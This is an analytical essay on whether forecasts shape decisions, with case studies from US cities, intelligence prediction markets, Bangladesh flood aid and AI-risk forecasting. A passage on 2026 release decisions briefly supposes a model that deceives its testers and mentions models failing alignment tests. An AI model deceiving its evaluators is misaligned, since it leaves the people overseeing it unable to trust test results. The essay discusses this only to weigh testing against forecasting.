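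Better presentation can improve people's judgments. Participants in Vivalt and Coville's experiments came closer to the correct weighting when they saw a study's sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval. Toma and Bell (2024) asked 192 employees of 22 US federal agencies to judge the value of five hypothetical programmes, and tested aids meant to make them more sensitive to a programme's impact. Vivalt and Coville count these aids among the methods that have had some success. A forecasting tool could report how many comparable questions it has answered and how it scored on them, though nobody seems to have tested this with officials.

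Institutions may not act on good evidence, even when they produced it themselves. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials in which 30 US cities tested changes to letters and emails, for instance to get more people to pay their bills on time. The cities adopted only 27% of the tested changes. They adopted 30% of those that had a statistically significant benefit and 25% of those that appeared to do harm.

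The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had already been sending the letter before the trial. Cities adopted the change 67% of the time (14 of 21) if they had, and 12% of the time (6 of 52) if the letter was new. Researchers and staff of the units that design such trials had expected a gap of 11 percentage points, not 55. The follow-up wasn't a randomised experiment, so something else about the established letters could explain part of the gap, but the gap was just as large when DellaVigna and colleagues compared letters within the same city. They attribute it to inertia, because changing the wording of a letter is easy but starting to send one takes staff and a routine. City employees said more priority from their leaders would help most, and ranked stronger evidence among the least helpful changes.

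This suggests a more accurate forecasting tool would do little for an institution that has no routine for using forecasts. An AI company would probably do better to add a forecast to a form its release committee already fills in than to send the committee a separate report. The child-protection trials are consistent with this, since the Colorado teams looked up the score during a meeting they already held every weekday.

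### A trial that could settle more of the question

A randomised trial needs thousands of similar decisions, and AI companies release too few major models to run one on release decisions. Suppose instead that a company receives many requests from security researchers for a model with fewer safeguards, and refuses 30% of them. Reviewers have to judge whether each applicant would misuse the model. For each request, a forecasting tool could estimate the probability of confirmed misuse within a year if the company grants access.

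The company would randomly assign applicants to one of these groups:

- **Usual process:** reviewers see only the applicant's file.
- **Own estimate:** reviewers also write down their own probability of misuse before deciding.
- **Forecast:** reviewers write down their own probability, then see the tool's forecast and may revise it.

Comparing the last two groups would show what the forecast adds, and comparing the first two would show how much reviewers gain just from stopping to think. The experiment with GPT-4-Turbo couldn't separate that gain from the effect of the advice. Applicants who reapply should stay in the same group, as families did in Colorado. Otherwise a reviewer might remember an earlier forecast and use it in a case meant to have none.

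The tool should make forecasts for all the groups but keep them hidden in the first two. Since nobody can act on a hidden forecast, researchers could use the requests granted in those groups to measure how accurate the tool is when its warnings don't change the outcome. Counting misuse across each whole group, including refused applicants, would also prevent successful warnings from looking like false alarms, because the group's total misuse would fall if forecasts led reviewers to refuse dangerous applicants.

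The researchers should publish their outcome measures before the trial begins. They could measure beliefs by the Brier score of reviewers' final probabilities on granted requests in the last two groups, adjusted for differences in which requests reviewers grant. They could measure decisions by the share of requests that reviewers refuse, and results by the amount of confirmed misuse, as judged by investigators who don't know which group an applicant was in. They would also need to count the legitimate researchers the company turned away, because refusing everyone would eliminate misuse of the model but seriously hinder security research. Some refused applicants will turn to a rival's model, and investigators should also count any misuse they can trace there.

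It also helps to name an outcome that the forecasts shouldn't affect. The Colorado trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans in advance, lists childhood cancer as one. A drop in cancer among children with scores would have given the researchers reason to suspect a flaw in the trial. The AI company could likewise check whether forecasts seem to change how many applicants pay their bills late.

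The trial would need far more requests to detect an improvement in outcomes than a change in decisions. It would need about 1,400 requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 30% to 35%, and about 10,800 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall in misuse from 2% to 1.5%. A single company might not receive that many, so several companies might have to run the trial together, or a regulator might have to run it.

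A trial of this kind could show whether reviewers heed a forecast when a refusal would lose the company one customer. Directors deciding whether to delay a flagship model would have much more money at stake and might respond differently to the same tool. Catastrophes are too rare for any such trial to measure an effect on them.

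## Institutional cases: what governments and companies did with forecasts

Institutions could get good forecasts from crowds long before they could get them from language models, but most made little use of them. US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market for ten years, and their analysts cited it once or twice a year. Forecasts have led to action faster where an institution agreed beforehand what it would do at a given probability. In Bangladesh in 2020, for example, a flood forecast triggered the release of $5.2 million in aid within hours.

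### The US intelligence market

In 2010 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, opened a prediction market on the government's classified network. Staff traded points on the outcomes of world events. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people had made 190,000 forecasts by the time the funding ran out in 2020. One person interviewed for the paper estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited the market in that time.

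The market was probably at least as accurate as the reports, but the evidence is weaker than the market's supporters suggest. Researchers took 99 predictions from 41 well-regarded reports and asked five experienced analysts what probability the reports implied for each one. On average, the market's forecasts were 30 percentage points away from what happened, and the analysts' readings of the reports were 42 points away. However, the analysts had also recorded their own forecasts before reading the reports, and a reanalysis found no significant difference in accuracy between those forecasts and the market's. The reports may have done badly partly because it is hard to extract a probability from them. The market was also poorly calibrated on these questions. Of the 15 events it gave a 60% to 80% chance, only four happened.

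The test did show how vague the reports were. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two analysts answered, their readings of the same report differed by at least 50 percentage points. A policymaker could have concluded that a conflict was likely or unlikely, depending on who briefed them.

Nobody took permanent responsibility for the market. The National Intelligence Council took it over for a while, then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a finished tool was not a research agency's job. The forecasts from IARPA's 2010 to 2015 tournament, which made superforecasters famous, were used even less. They were more accurate than the market's, but none of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to put them in a finished report.

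The 25 interviewees were analysts and officials who knew the market or the tournament. The researchers sorted the answers by obstacle, and one answer could count towards several.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Analysts had no incentive to use forecasts, or no office was responsible | 60% |
| Decision-makers weren't interested in probabilities | 56% |
| People didn't know or believe that the forecasts were accurate | 48% |
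| The tools were hard to use | 8% |
| People distrusted unfamiliar methods | 8% |

These percentages are rough because the researchers found most interviewees through their own contacts and sorted answers to a question about how to make future projects last, not why these projects had failed. Still, the gap between the top three obstacles and the bottom two is too large to dismiss.

Analysts had good reasons to stay away from the market. A numerical forecast leaves a record of who was wrong, and a market gives a junior analyst's view the same weight as a senior one's. One analyst had assumed that the people using the market were bored and had no real job to do. Another interviewee said that most major decisions don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That may be true, but an official can't know whether it holds for a particular decision without first working out the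 probability at which that decision would change.

Many interviewees thought the solution was a senior champion with a budget who would ask to see the forecasts. One suggested putting some forecasts in the President's Daily Brief, because other offices would then want to include forecasts in their own work.

### Cosmic Bazaar

The British government opened its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. According to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021), 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts in the first year. They used only public information to answer questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date. The site ranked them by accuracy. About 200 of them took part regularly.

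Cosmic Bazaar had 2,000 forecasters by February 2023, when it began posting the same questions as INFER, a US platform, including some about AI. When announcing the project, INFER (2023) mentioned both platforms' positive impact on policy but gave no example. A former intelligence officer wrote in Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* that it was probably too early to assess the impact. Cosmic Bazaar's results aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how accurate its forecasts were or whether they changed any minister's decisions.

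Its fate is also unclear. In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) invited suppliers of crowd forecasting software to come forward, so some officials still wanted such forecasts. But a former Treasury official who now runs a forecasting centre writes that Britain has closed its internal forecasting market, presumably this one.

### The Czech tournament

*Forecasting for Policy (FORPOL)*, by the Czech think tank Czech Priorities, describes a forecasting tournament designed around what officials wanted to know. It ran from October 2022 to March 2023, and nearly all of its 54 questions were written with 16 public institutions and ministry departments. Topics included the demand for teachers, household debt and the supply of forensic experts. The think tank gave its partners written reports with the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, then held follow-up meetings to plan how to use them.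 Its staff sometimes drafted emails that officials could use to forward the results to colleagues.

A handful of partners acted on the reports. One case concerned the redesign of debt relief in a country where about 6% of people are behind on their debts. In another, Slovakia's finance ministry wanted probabilities for extreme economic scenarios to check its own judgment. Other partners said they had used the forecasts, but Czech Priorities saw no evidence of it. It advises others to expect only about a quarter of promising contacts to complete the process.

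The tournament's accuracy is hard to judge because officials often asked about the distant future, and many questions had no answer by the end. The forecasters also lost interest. Czech Priorities wrote in an interim report that weekly participants fell by about 75%, from roughly 160 to 40, and that the narrow questions most useful to officials often discouraged participants.

The think tank's best example came earlier, when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. According to widely circulated estimates, tens of thousands of refugees would reach the Czech Republic by the end of the year. The think tank's forecasters quickly produced figures, which the think tank turned into scenarios of 300,000 and 500,000 refugees. Over 430,000 came. Several ministries used a study on integrating the refugees, which included the scenarios, to plan support for housing, schooling and jobs.

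This is a rare case in which an accurate forecast is known to have reached the people making plans. Its effect is harder to judge, since ministries would have seen the arrivals for themselves within weeks. The forecast was also part of a study they had a use for. Czech Priorities found that partners usually did nothing with a forecast when they merely thought it would be interesting or would support their case.

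### Prediction markets inside companies

Companies should find forecasts easier to use than governments do, because they can see the effect on profits. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied internal markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company. Employees traded on outcomes such as sales and whether projects would finish on time. The markets beat the companies' own experts, with a mean squared error (the equivalent of the Brier score for quantities) up to 25% lower. Google's market was too optimistic about Google, but the errors generally shrank as traders gained experience.

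Even so, such markets remained rare. Google's first one eventually closed, and employees started another in 2020. The founder of two firms that supply forecasting software says they have worked with more than 150 companies, agencies and think tanks, and that no client cancelled because the forecasts were inaccurate. He says clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because managers didn't use the results. He describes managers who accepted forecasts that supported their plans but ignored forecasts of late launches or overspent budgets, because acting on them would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control. He has a motive to blame his customers, but his account agrees with what the American analysts said.

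### Forecasts and emergency aid

Humanitarian agencies have had the same trouble with far more at stake. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which the US government funds, began warning of a food crisis in the Horn of Africa in August 2010. In March 2011 it warned that famine was possible in Somalia if the spring rains failed. The rains failed, and the United Nations declared a famine on July 20. Large-scale funding arrived only after the declaration, eleven months after the first warnings. The epidemiologists Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson later estimated that the crisis killed about 258,000 people between October 2010 and April 2012, around half of them children under five.

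The forecasts were public, specific and largely right. But no donor had said what it would do if they reached a certain level, so after each new warning donors discussed again whether things were bad enough to act.

The UN tried a different approach on Bangladesh's Jamuna River in 2020. In late June, before the floods, officials approved a plan that fixed who would receive money, what they would do with it and which forecasts would release it. Hassan (2021), in *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*, describes two triggers, both measured at the Bahadurabad gauging station:

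- **Readiness:** a ten-day forecast gives a more than 50% chance that the flow will exceed 100,000 cubic metres a second over three days, as happens about once in five years.
- **Activation:** a five-day forecast puts the water at least 0.85 metres above the government's danger level.

The second trigger allowed for forecast error. The planners wanted to act on one-in-ten-year floods, when the water rises a metre above the danger level and starts to enter people's houses. Because the five-day forecast was typically wrong by 15 to 30 centimetres, they set the trigger 15 centimetres lower, accepting some unnecessary payments to miss fewer floods.

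The river forecast reached the first trigger on July 4. The UN's emergency fund had its approval letters ready and allocated money within four hours, the fastest allocation in its history. The Centre for Humanitarian Data puts the amount at $5.2 million. The second trigger followed on July 11, and the World Food Programme began sending money to people's phones on July 14, three days before the forecast peak. In all, 23,434 households received 4,500 taka each, enough for about two weeks' food.

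The money seems to have helped. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) compared these households with others on the same lists that received nothing. Three months later, children in the households that got the money were 5% more likely to have eaten at least three meals the day before, and respondents there reported 18.7% higher life satisfaction. In a second survey, the paid households were 62% less likely to recall going a whole day without food during the flood. They were also more likely to have moved people and livestock to safety, either because they had cash in time or because the payment alerted them to the danger.

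The study wasn't a randomised experiment. The World Food Programme paid only through bKash, a mobile-money company, and the comparison group was households without an active bKash account. Those households may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as wealth.

The main comparison is also between early money and no money, so it provides little evidence of how much better early money is than late money. *The importance of being early*, an earlier version of the paper, claimed in its abstract that acting even one day earlier near the peak improved welfare. The published version omits that claim from its abstract and adds a question mark to the title.

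### Whether advance commitment made the difference

Somalia and Bangladesh are too different for a direct comparison to prove much. Droughts develop over months, while floods develop over days. The militant group al-Shabaab controlled much of the famine area and had banned many aid agencies, and American counterterrorism law made others afraid to work there. An automatic payment would not have solved those problems. Somalia also needed hundreds of millions of dollars, which is harder for donors to promise in advance than five million.

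The Jamuna's previous severe flood, in 2019, is a much better comparison. The river, the emergency fund and the form of aid were the same, but there was no agreement in advance, and cash from the fund reached households 100 days after the peak. Hassan's reconstruction of past floods indicates that 2019 would have met both triggers. The reconstruction uses historical data, so it doesn't prove that forecasters saw the flood coming in time. But a poor forecast can't explain so long a delay after the peak, because by then everybody knew about the flood.

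Advance commitment probably explains most of the gain in speed. *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*, the Centre for Disaster Protection's review of the pilot, also credits the advance plans. The attention a new project gets could explain some of the gain, but the mechanism worked again four years later, in July 2024, when the river forecasts reached the triggers and the fund released $6.2 million (Daily Sun, *UN disburses $6.2M to support vulnerable flood-hit families in Bangladesh*, 2024). ReliefWeb describes aid arriving four days before the flood. However, agencies have more reason to publicise triggers that worked than those that failed.

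The forecasts didn't have to be especially accurate. In Hassan's reconstruction of the years since 1987, the river met the readiness trigger five times but went on to meet the activation trigger only twice. Three other floods met the activation trigger without any readiness warning. An intelligence analyst with that record would struggle to be heard, but the UN could use the forecasts because it had decided beforehand how many mistakes it would tolerate.

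An AI company could make a similar commitment. Its board might agree to delay a new model's release by 60 days and run more tests if a named tool estimates the chance of serious harm from the model at above 5%. The directors would debate the threshold before they knew which product it would delay. They could still abandon the rule when it became expensive, so an outside body would have to hold them to it, much as the UN fund had a separate team, led by the Bangladesh Red Crescent, check the forecasts twice a day.

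The forecasts behind such rules are easier to check for floods than for AI models. Giving people money doesn't change the height of the river, so everyone can see afterwards whether the forecast was right. Delaying a model, however, can make a correct warning look like a false alarm. A company could avoid this by tying the rule to something its decision doesn't affect, such as the probability that the model will pass a test of dangerous skills before release.

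Some practitioners would be uneasy about any automatic rule. At a June 2026 panel on forecasting, Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, said she wants predictive tools to take her "up to the point of decision", with a human responsible for what happens next (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). The Bangladesh rule is closer to this than it appears, since named officials approved it and could answer for it. If it had been triggered by mistake, some very poor families would have received money they needed anyway. Her warning applies much more strongly to actions that are hard to undo. Automatically delaying a model's release is fairly safe, but automatically releasing a model whenever the forecast is below 5% would be reckless.

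### Why officials ignore forecasts

Officials often have no use for the questions that forecasters answer. The former Treasury official, who has since run forecasting workshops for government teams and AI companies, says senior officials frequently don't know which risks to look at. Meanwhile, forecasters spend weeks on the exact wording of questions that nobody in government asked. He reports that people building AI forecasting tools keep discovering that their users want help finding the right question more than they want a probability.

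At the Harvard panel, Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute proposed starting from the questions policymakers care about. The Czech tournament did that, but only a handful of partners acted on the forecasts. Better questions therefore seem necessary but far from sufficient for getting forecasts used.

A forecast also has to get past the people who control what a minister reads. According to the former Treasury official, a minister's private office is likely to send back a bare percentage in a briefing, marked as too technical. He worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly. Czech officials had a milder version of the problem, because a probability in one chapter of a policy document looks odd if the other chapters have none.

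He thinks the main benefit of numbers is that they expose disagreement. Two people can agree in a meeting that something is "likely", then write down probabilities and find they are 40 percentage points apart. They then have to explain their reasoning, which may improve the policy even if nobody ever learns whose estimate was closer. This is plausible and fits the wide disagreement over what the intelligence reports meant, but he sells this kind of help and offers no measurements. If he is right, officials could get much of the benefit by taking five minutes to write down their own probabilities before the discussion.

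Experts have their own reasons to avoid giving numerical forecasts. Philip Tetlock, who led the research on superforecasters, told the panel that a high-status expert who enters a forecasting contest can at best tie and will more likely lose standing.

Officials who ignored forecasters may also have lost less than it seems. The Institute for Progress's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) examines the well-known claim that the best amateurs beat intelligence analysts by 30%. It traces the claim to an unpublished study that reported a 35% gap, but the researchers had combined the amateurs' forecasts using a better method than they used for the analysts'. A fair comparison reduced the amateurs' lead to 10%, which could have been due to chance. In another project, with 217 questions about infectious diseases, experienced forecasters were only 3% better than the average expert, and experts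 with forecasting experience did best.

Sometimes officials with access to intelligence would clearly have done worse by relying on crowd forecasts instead. From early December 2021, US intelligence was warning of a notable risk that Russia would invade Ukraine, but Metaculus users didn't put the chance above 50% until mid-February. Six days before the invasion, they gave a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv.

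Decision-makers also want explanations. The Institute for Progress quotes the forecaster Michael Story as saying that during the Covid-19 pandemic Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, got the most use from qualitative material on how the virus spread and what might stop it, rather than from forecasts of case numbers. The intelligence study contains a hint that explanations can improve judgment even when the forecast is poor. In 37 cases, an analyst read a report and moved their estimate in the opposite direction to its prediction. The new estimate was more accurate in 32 of them, apparently because the analysts had learned something from the reasoning while rejecting the conclusion.

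### What cheap automated forecasts change

Automated tools remove several of the practical difficulties. The FutureSearch tool described earlier costs $8 per forecast, so forecasting all 54 Czech questions would cost $432. The answers would arrive the same day instead of after a three-week round, and there would be no volunteers to lose interest in dull questions. An official could ask about something as narrow as next year's shortage of forensic experts, then ask again with different assumptions.

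The tools also write out their reasoning, whereas the American market never systematically collected its participants' reasoning. This should help with the complaint that a bare number is useless, provided the written reasons actually produced the number. The tools can suggest questions too, though the benchmarks don't test this.

However, only two of the 25 American interviewees gave answers related to ease of use, which cheap tools improve, and one of those two cited a lack of time. Almost half mentioned doubts about accuracy, which may fade as the tools build a public record. But if top forecasters are only slightly more accurate than government experts, a tool that matches those forecasters will be most useful on the many questions for which no expert is available.

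Automation has a mixed effect on accountability. An analyst may be happier to cite a machine's forecast than to make one, because any error won't go on the analyst's record. But a stored forecast showing a 14% risk would embarrass a director who went ahead if the bad outcome then happened, so cautious managers may prefer that nobody runs the tool.

More forecasts could make policymakers' attention scarcer. One interviewee told Samotin and colleagues that forecasts of this kind end up in the stack of papers that a policymaker means to read but rarely does. A regulator that updates hundreds of forecasts every week will add much more to read, and someone will still have to choose the few that the minister should see. In 2017, CNAS, a Washington think tank, was already advising governments to build predictions into a framework for making decisions.

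Low prices also make it easier to run a tool repeatedly and pick a convenient answer. Suppose that repeated forecasts of a model's risk average 6%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points because of changes in wording and randomness. A manager who runs the tool ten times can expect the lowest forecast to be about 3%. If the company's threshold is 5%, the average supports delaying the release, but the manager will be tempted to show the board the lowest forecast, which supports going ahead. Asking a human panel ten times would be too expensive. A company that wants to prevent this has to commit to the tool, the wording and the number of runs before anyone sees a result.

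## Case reports: forecasts in decisions about AI risk

Donors have spent tens of millions of dollars on forecasting research, much of it about AI, and in 2026 a public dispute began over what the research had achieved. The best-documented result is a $25 million grant programme for AI benchmarks, which a forecasting tournament helped inspire. Forecasters say they have also influenced AI companies and national security officials, but most of the evidence is confidential.

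### The dispute over funding

Marcus Abramovitch started the argument with *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026). He wrote it for members of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. He estimates that the movement's donors have put nearly $100 million into forecasting. Abramovitch was the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year, so he would gain status if forecasting proved useful.

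He argues that after so much funding, supporters of forecasting should be able to show that it has led to better decisions, and he sees no proof that it has. Donors to other causes can point to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, or to about 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity. He suspects that forecasting's supporters keep paying because it is fun and feels productive. He adds that if forecasts were really valuable, most of the money would have gone to forecasters answering important questions, but much of it went to platforms and software.

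The $100 million is a rough figure. Abramovitch hadn't added up every grant, and he accepted a correction from the Swift Centre, a forecasting group that had not received the millions he listed and earns most of its income from clients. The total also covers forecasting on every subject, and the record he criticises is mostly that of human forecasters, not automated tools.

Josh Rosenberg, who co-founded and runs the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that much of the influence is real but secret. He says the institute has informed AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company will add as its models become more capable. He says it has also advised senior US national security officials and informed research at American and British agencies. He thinks critics should compare the institute with think tanks, whose effects are also hard to trace, and points out that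 it is only a little over three years old.

The best argument for his side is that governments and donors are spending billions on AI policy, so even a small improvement could be worth a lot. If forecasts made $10 billion of that spending 1% more effective, the gain would be worth $100 million, enough to repay everything on Abramovitch's list. But nobody has shown publicly that the gain is 1% rather than 0.01%, or that there is any gain. Abramovitch wants the institute to estimate how much each changed decision was worth and how much its forecasts raised the chance of the change. Without such estimates, readers can't tell whether a forecast that "informed" a decision settled it or was only glanced at by a committee.

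Rosenberg's job depends on donors valuing this work, as Abramovitch pointed out, but he concedes that its impact has been far from what he dreamed of. He thinks numerical forecasts work best alongside detailed research, which often doesn't exist, and that forecasters still struggle to fit conditional forecasts to what decision-makers need. He also says the institute's studies include too few people who expect AI to transform the world soon, which makes it hard to test their view against the view that change will be more gradual. He says he is uncertain whether forecasting research will have enough impact.

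Companies and security agencies rarely let advisers describe their deliberations, so secrecy is a reasonable excuse, but outsiders can't give much credit for benefits they can't check. The institute has shown its case studies to its funders and had them judge the value, though an independent evaluator would be more convincing. Abramovitch offered to sign a confidentiality agreement, and someone given access on those terms could ask the decision-makers what they would have done without the forecast.

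Proving that forecasts influenced decisions wouldn't settle the dispute, because a forecast can make a decision worse. When the Swift Centre mentioned that it had helped leading AI companies with their decisions, one commenter replied that this was probably harmful, but admitted to not knowing enough to be sure. The concern was that working with such companies speeds up a dangerous technology. Another critic argued that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk may have made the scaling policies worse. Rosenberg answered that the institute's work in this area has mostly been on biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and experts roughly agree. That is a fair answer to the point about extinction, but both groups could be wrong. Even an accurate forecast can raise the risk, as Tool A did when it led a company to release models it would otherwise have held back.

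Abramovitch also argues that people adopt very useful things quickly, as they did chatbots. One defender of forecasting replied that seat belts and childproof medicine caps were useful long before most people used them. The defender seems to be right about institutions, given the American cities that failed to adopt changes even after their own trials showed that the changes worked. If so, donors who want better decisions should spend less on making forecasts more accurate and more on getting people to use them.

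An employee of Founders Pledge, a charity that has made many forecasting grants, defends a different benefit, the process of making forecasts. Almost everyone this employee interviewed while looking into a grant to a security think tank saw good forecasts as a side effect. They valued the process more because it made people ask useful questions and discuss their disagreements openly. If they are right, a tool that returns a number in five minutes may leave out the most useful part of forecasting.

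The economist Eva Vivalt, who studied how policymakers weigh research findings, says she is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, which may provide better evidence.

Coefficient Giving, the main funder, had already closed its Forecasting Fund on March 30, 2026, though it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI. In its *Request for Proposals*, the foundation had planned to spend $8 million to $10 million on AI tools for forecasting and sound reasoning, but in February it told applicants to expect fewer grants. The foundation gave no reason in either notice, so the closure is little evidence that it agrees with Abramovitch.

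### A tournament and a call for benchmarks

The clearest public case of forecasts influencing a decision began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which all the forecasters were people. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited researchers to build harder tests of AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves. Its announcement cited the tournament as evidence that existing benchmarks couldn't settle arguments about AI's dangers. Sceptics and worried experts had made the same forecasts of benchmark scores but still disagreed about the risk, so new scores on those benchmarks would not show that either side was wrong.

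The foundation spent $25 million on the programme. According to Coefficient Giving's 2025 follow-up call for proposals, *Capability evaluations are not on track*, the British and American AI safety institutes have used some of the resulting benchmarks. These include LAB-Bench, for biology research, and Cybench, for hacking. The institutes ran both benchmarks on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the models' release.

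There is good evidence that the tournament contributed to the programme. The announcement cites the tournament and thanks Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute for comments on a draft, and Rosenberg says he was told that the tournament played a role. But the foundation might well have launched the programme anyway, because language models had just improved surprisingly fast and researchers on all sides were already complaining about the benchmarks. It is also unclear whether the programme lowered any risk, since a test before release does so only if a bad result would lead the company to act differently.

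The tournament was useful here even though its benchmark forecasts were much too low. The foundation learned from the agreement between the two sides, which was informative whether or not either side was right. The foundation also considered the risk that harder benchmarks might help developers build more capable AI, but judged that the benefits were greater.

Some of the money went back into forecasting. Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $100,000 for a benchmark of how well language models forecast, and gave Metaculus $532,400 for tournaments between models and people. A contest among human forecasters therefore helped fund tests of automated ones, and the institute benefited from the programme it cites as evidence of its own impact.

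### The study of biological risk

A company writing a scaling policy needs to know how much a new AI capability would raise the risk and how much its safeguards would lower it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports answers from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. These participants, all human, estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028.

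| Scenario | Median expert's estimate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies protect their models against jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's refusals), and the law requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that these measures lower the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the minimum in the definition, that would save about 850 lives a year on average. A government could compare this figure with the cost of screening, which it could not do with the 0.3% baseline alone.

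Most of the experts thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. In principle, this mistake about timing does not invalidate a conditional estimate, because the estimate is of the risk once AI passes the test, whenever that happens.

The estimate doesn't seem to have lasted. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a later survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. AI had passed the virology test by then, so the earlier figures would suggest an estimate near 1.5%, but the median was 0.3% again. The two surveys had different mixes of people and slightly different definitions. However, the second definition also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the estimate. Perhaps people overstate how much a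 single test result will change their minds. A company that had planned for a fivefold rise in risk would have relied on an estimate that few forecasters still seemed to hold.

The later survey also asked people to predict the results of a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted three core laboratory tasks, all with internet access and some also with language models. The median forecast was that 27% of those with language models and 12% of those without would complete all three tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters came closest and virologists did worst. Experts had expected AI to pass a written test years later than it did, but they greatly overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory.

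Three months later, 65 of the 77 made new forecasts after seeing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had also estimated what the risk would be if a repeat of the trial found that language models raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, and the median was 0.7%. A company could use such estimates to decide in advance which trial results would call for stronger safeguards, though the virology test is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact numbers.

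There is only weak evidence that the biological risk study changed a decision. Rosenberg says the institute has had focused partnerships with some of the organisations that manage these risks, and he believes its work affected important decisions, but he can't share most of the details. Although the estimates are public, outsiders can't check how they were used.

### Citations and other kinds of influence

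Citations are even weaker evidence. Rosenberg says that the International AI Safety Report, an assessment for policymakers, prominently cites the institute's research. That research could plausibly have reached the report through Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists him as a contributor, and Rosenberg names him as one of the experts who cite forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk. But a citation shows only that a writer found a forecast worth mentioning. A minister who receives the report may not read the page that cites the forecast, or may already have agreed with it.

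Rosenberg also mentions that forecasts influence the public. Popular videos draw on *AI 2027*, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours bases some of its advice on forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. People acted on these forecasts before anyone could check them, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, so a forecast can evidently have a lot of influence without being very accurate.

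In Rosenberg's examples, automated tools are mainly a subject of research. He says ForecastBench interested senior people in US national security because it suggested that AI would soon match the best human forecasters. He doesn't say that anyone used an automated tool to make a decision. Scott Alexander recalls that Google DeepMind had superforecasters predict the risks from one of its models, but those forecasters were also people.

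### Three decisions in 2026

The reported reasons for two major decisions in 2026 concerned what a model could already do or had already done. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic cited a leap in hacking ability when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which its safety chief said fell short of company standards in alignment tests. A third decision, a US executive order in June, called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Officials could use that access to test the models themselves.

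Testing makes some forecasts unnecessary. If a model deceives its testers, the company doesn't need to forecast how likely it is to deceive people. But a test doesn't show what will happen after the company decides whether to release the model. Holding back a model with strong hacking skills gains time only until rivals have something similar, so whoever makes the decision is relying on a forecast of how long that will take, even if nobody has written it down.

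A company that used a written forecast might not mention it in public. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI companies routinely consult forecasts and that they never do, and expects a company that consults them to say so in one announcement out of five. An announcement with no mention of a forecast should then lower their estimate that companies consult forecasts from 50% to 44%, and three in a row should lower it to 34%. Silence is therefore weak evidence that forecasts played no part, and better evidence that companies don't expect forecasts to persuade the public.

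When a company publishes the judgments behind its conclusions, outsiders can find the weak points. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a survey on the use of its models as part of its argument about the risks of automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the survey's framing and earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Similar points are worth checking in a confidential forecast, but only people who have seen the forecast can check them.

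### The treaty forecast

Scott Alexander, a prominent advocate of automated forecasting tools, rejected their answer the first time it seriously challenged his views. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he describes asking two of them how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch's tool put the chance at 1% and Preseen's at 2.2%. His movement had recently put its money and energy into such a treaty. He had an "uh oh" moment but didn't lose hope, because he thought the question was unlike those the tools are good at. He concedes that this is "a bad look" for someone who expects other people to be too stubborn to trust the tools.

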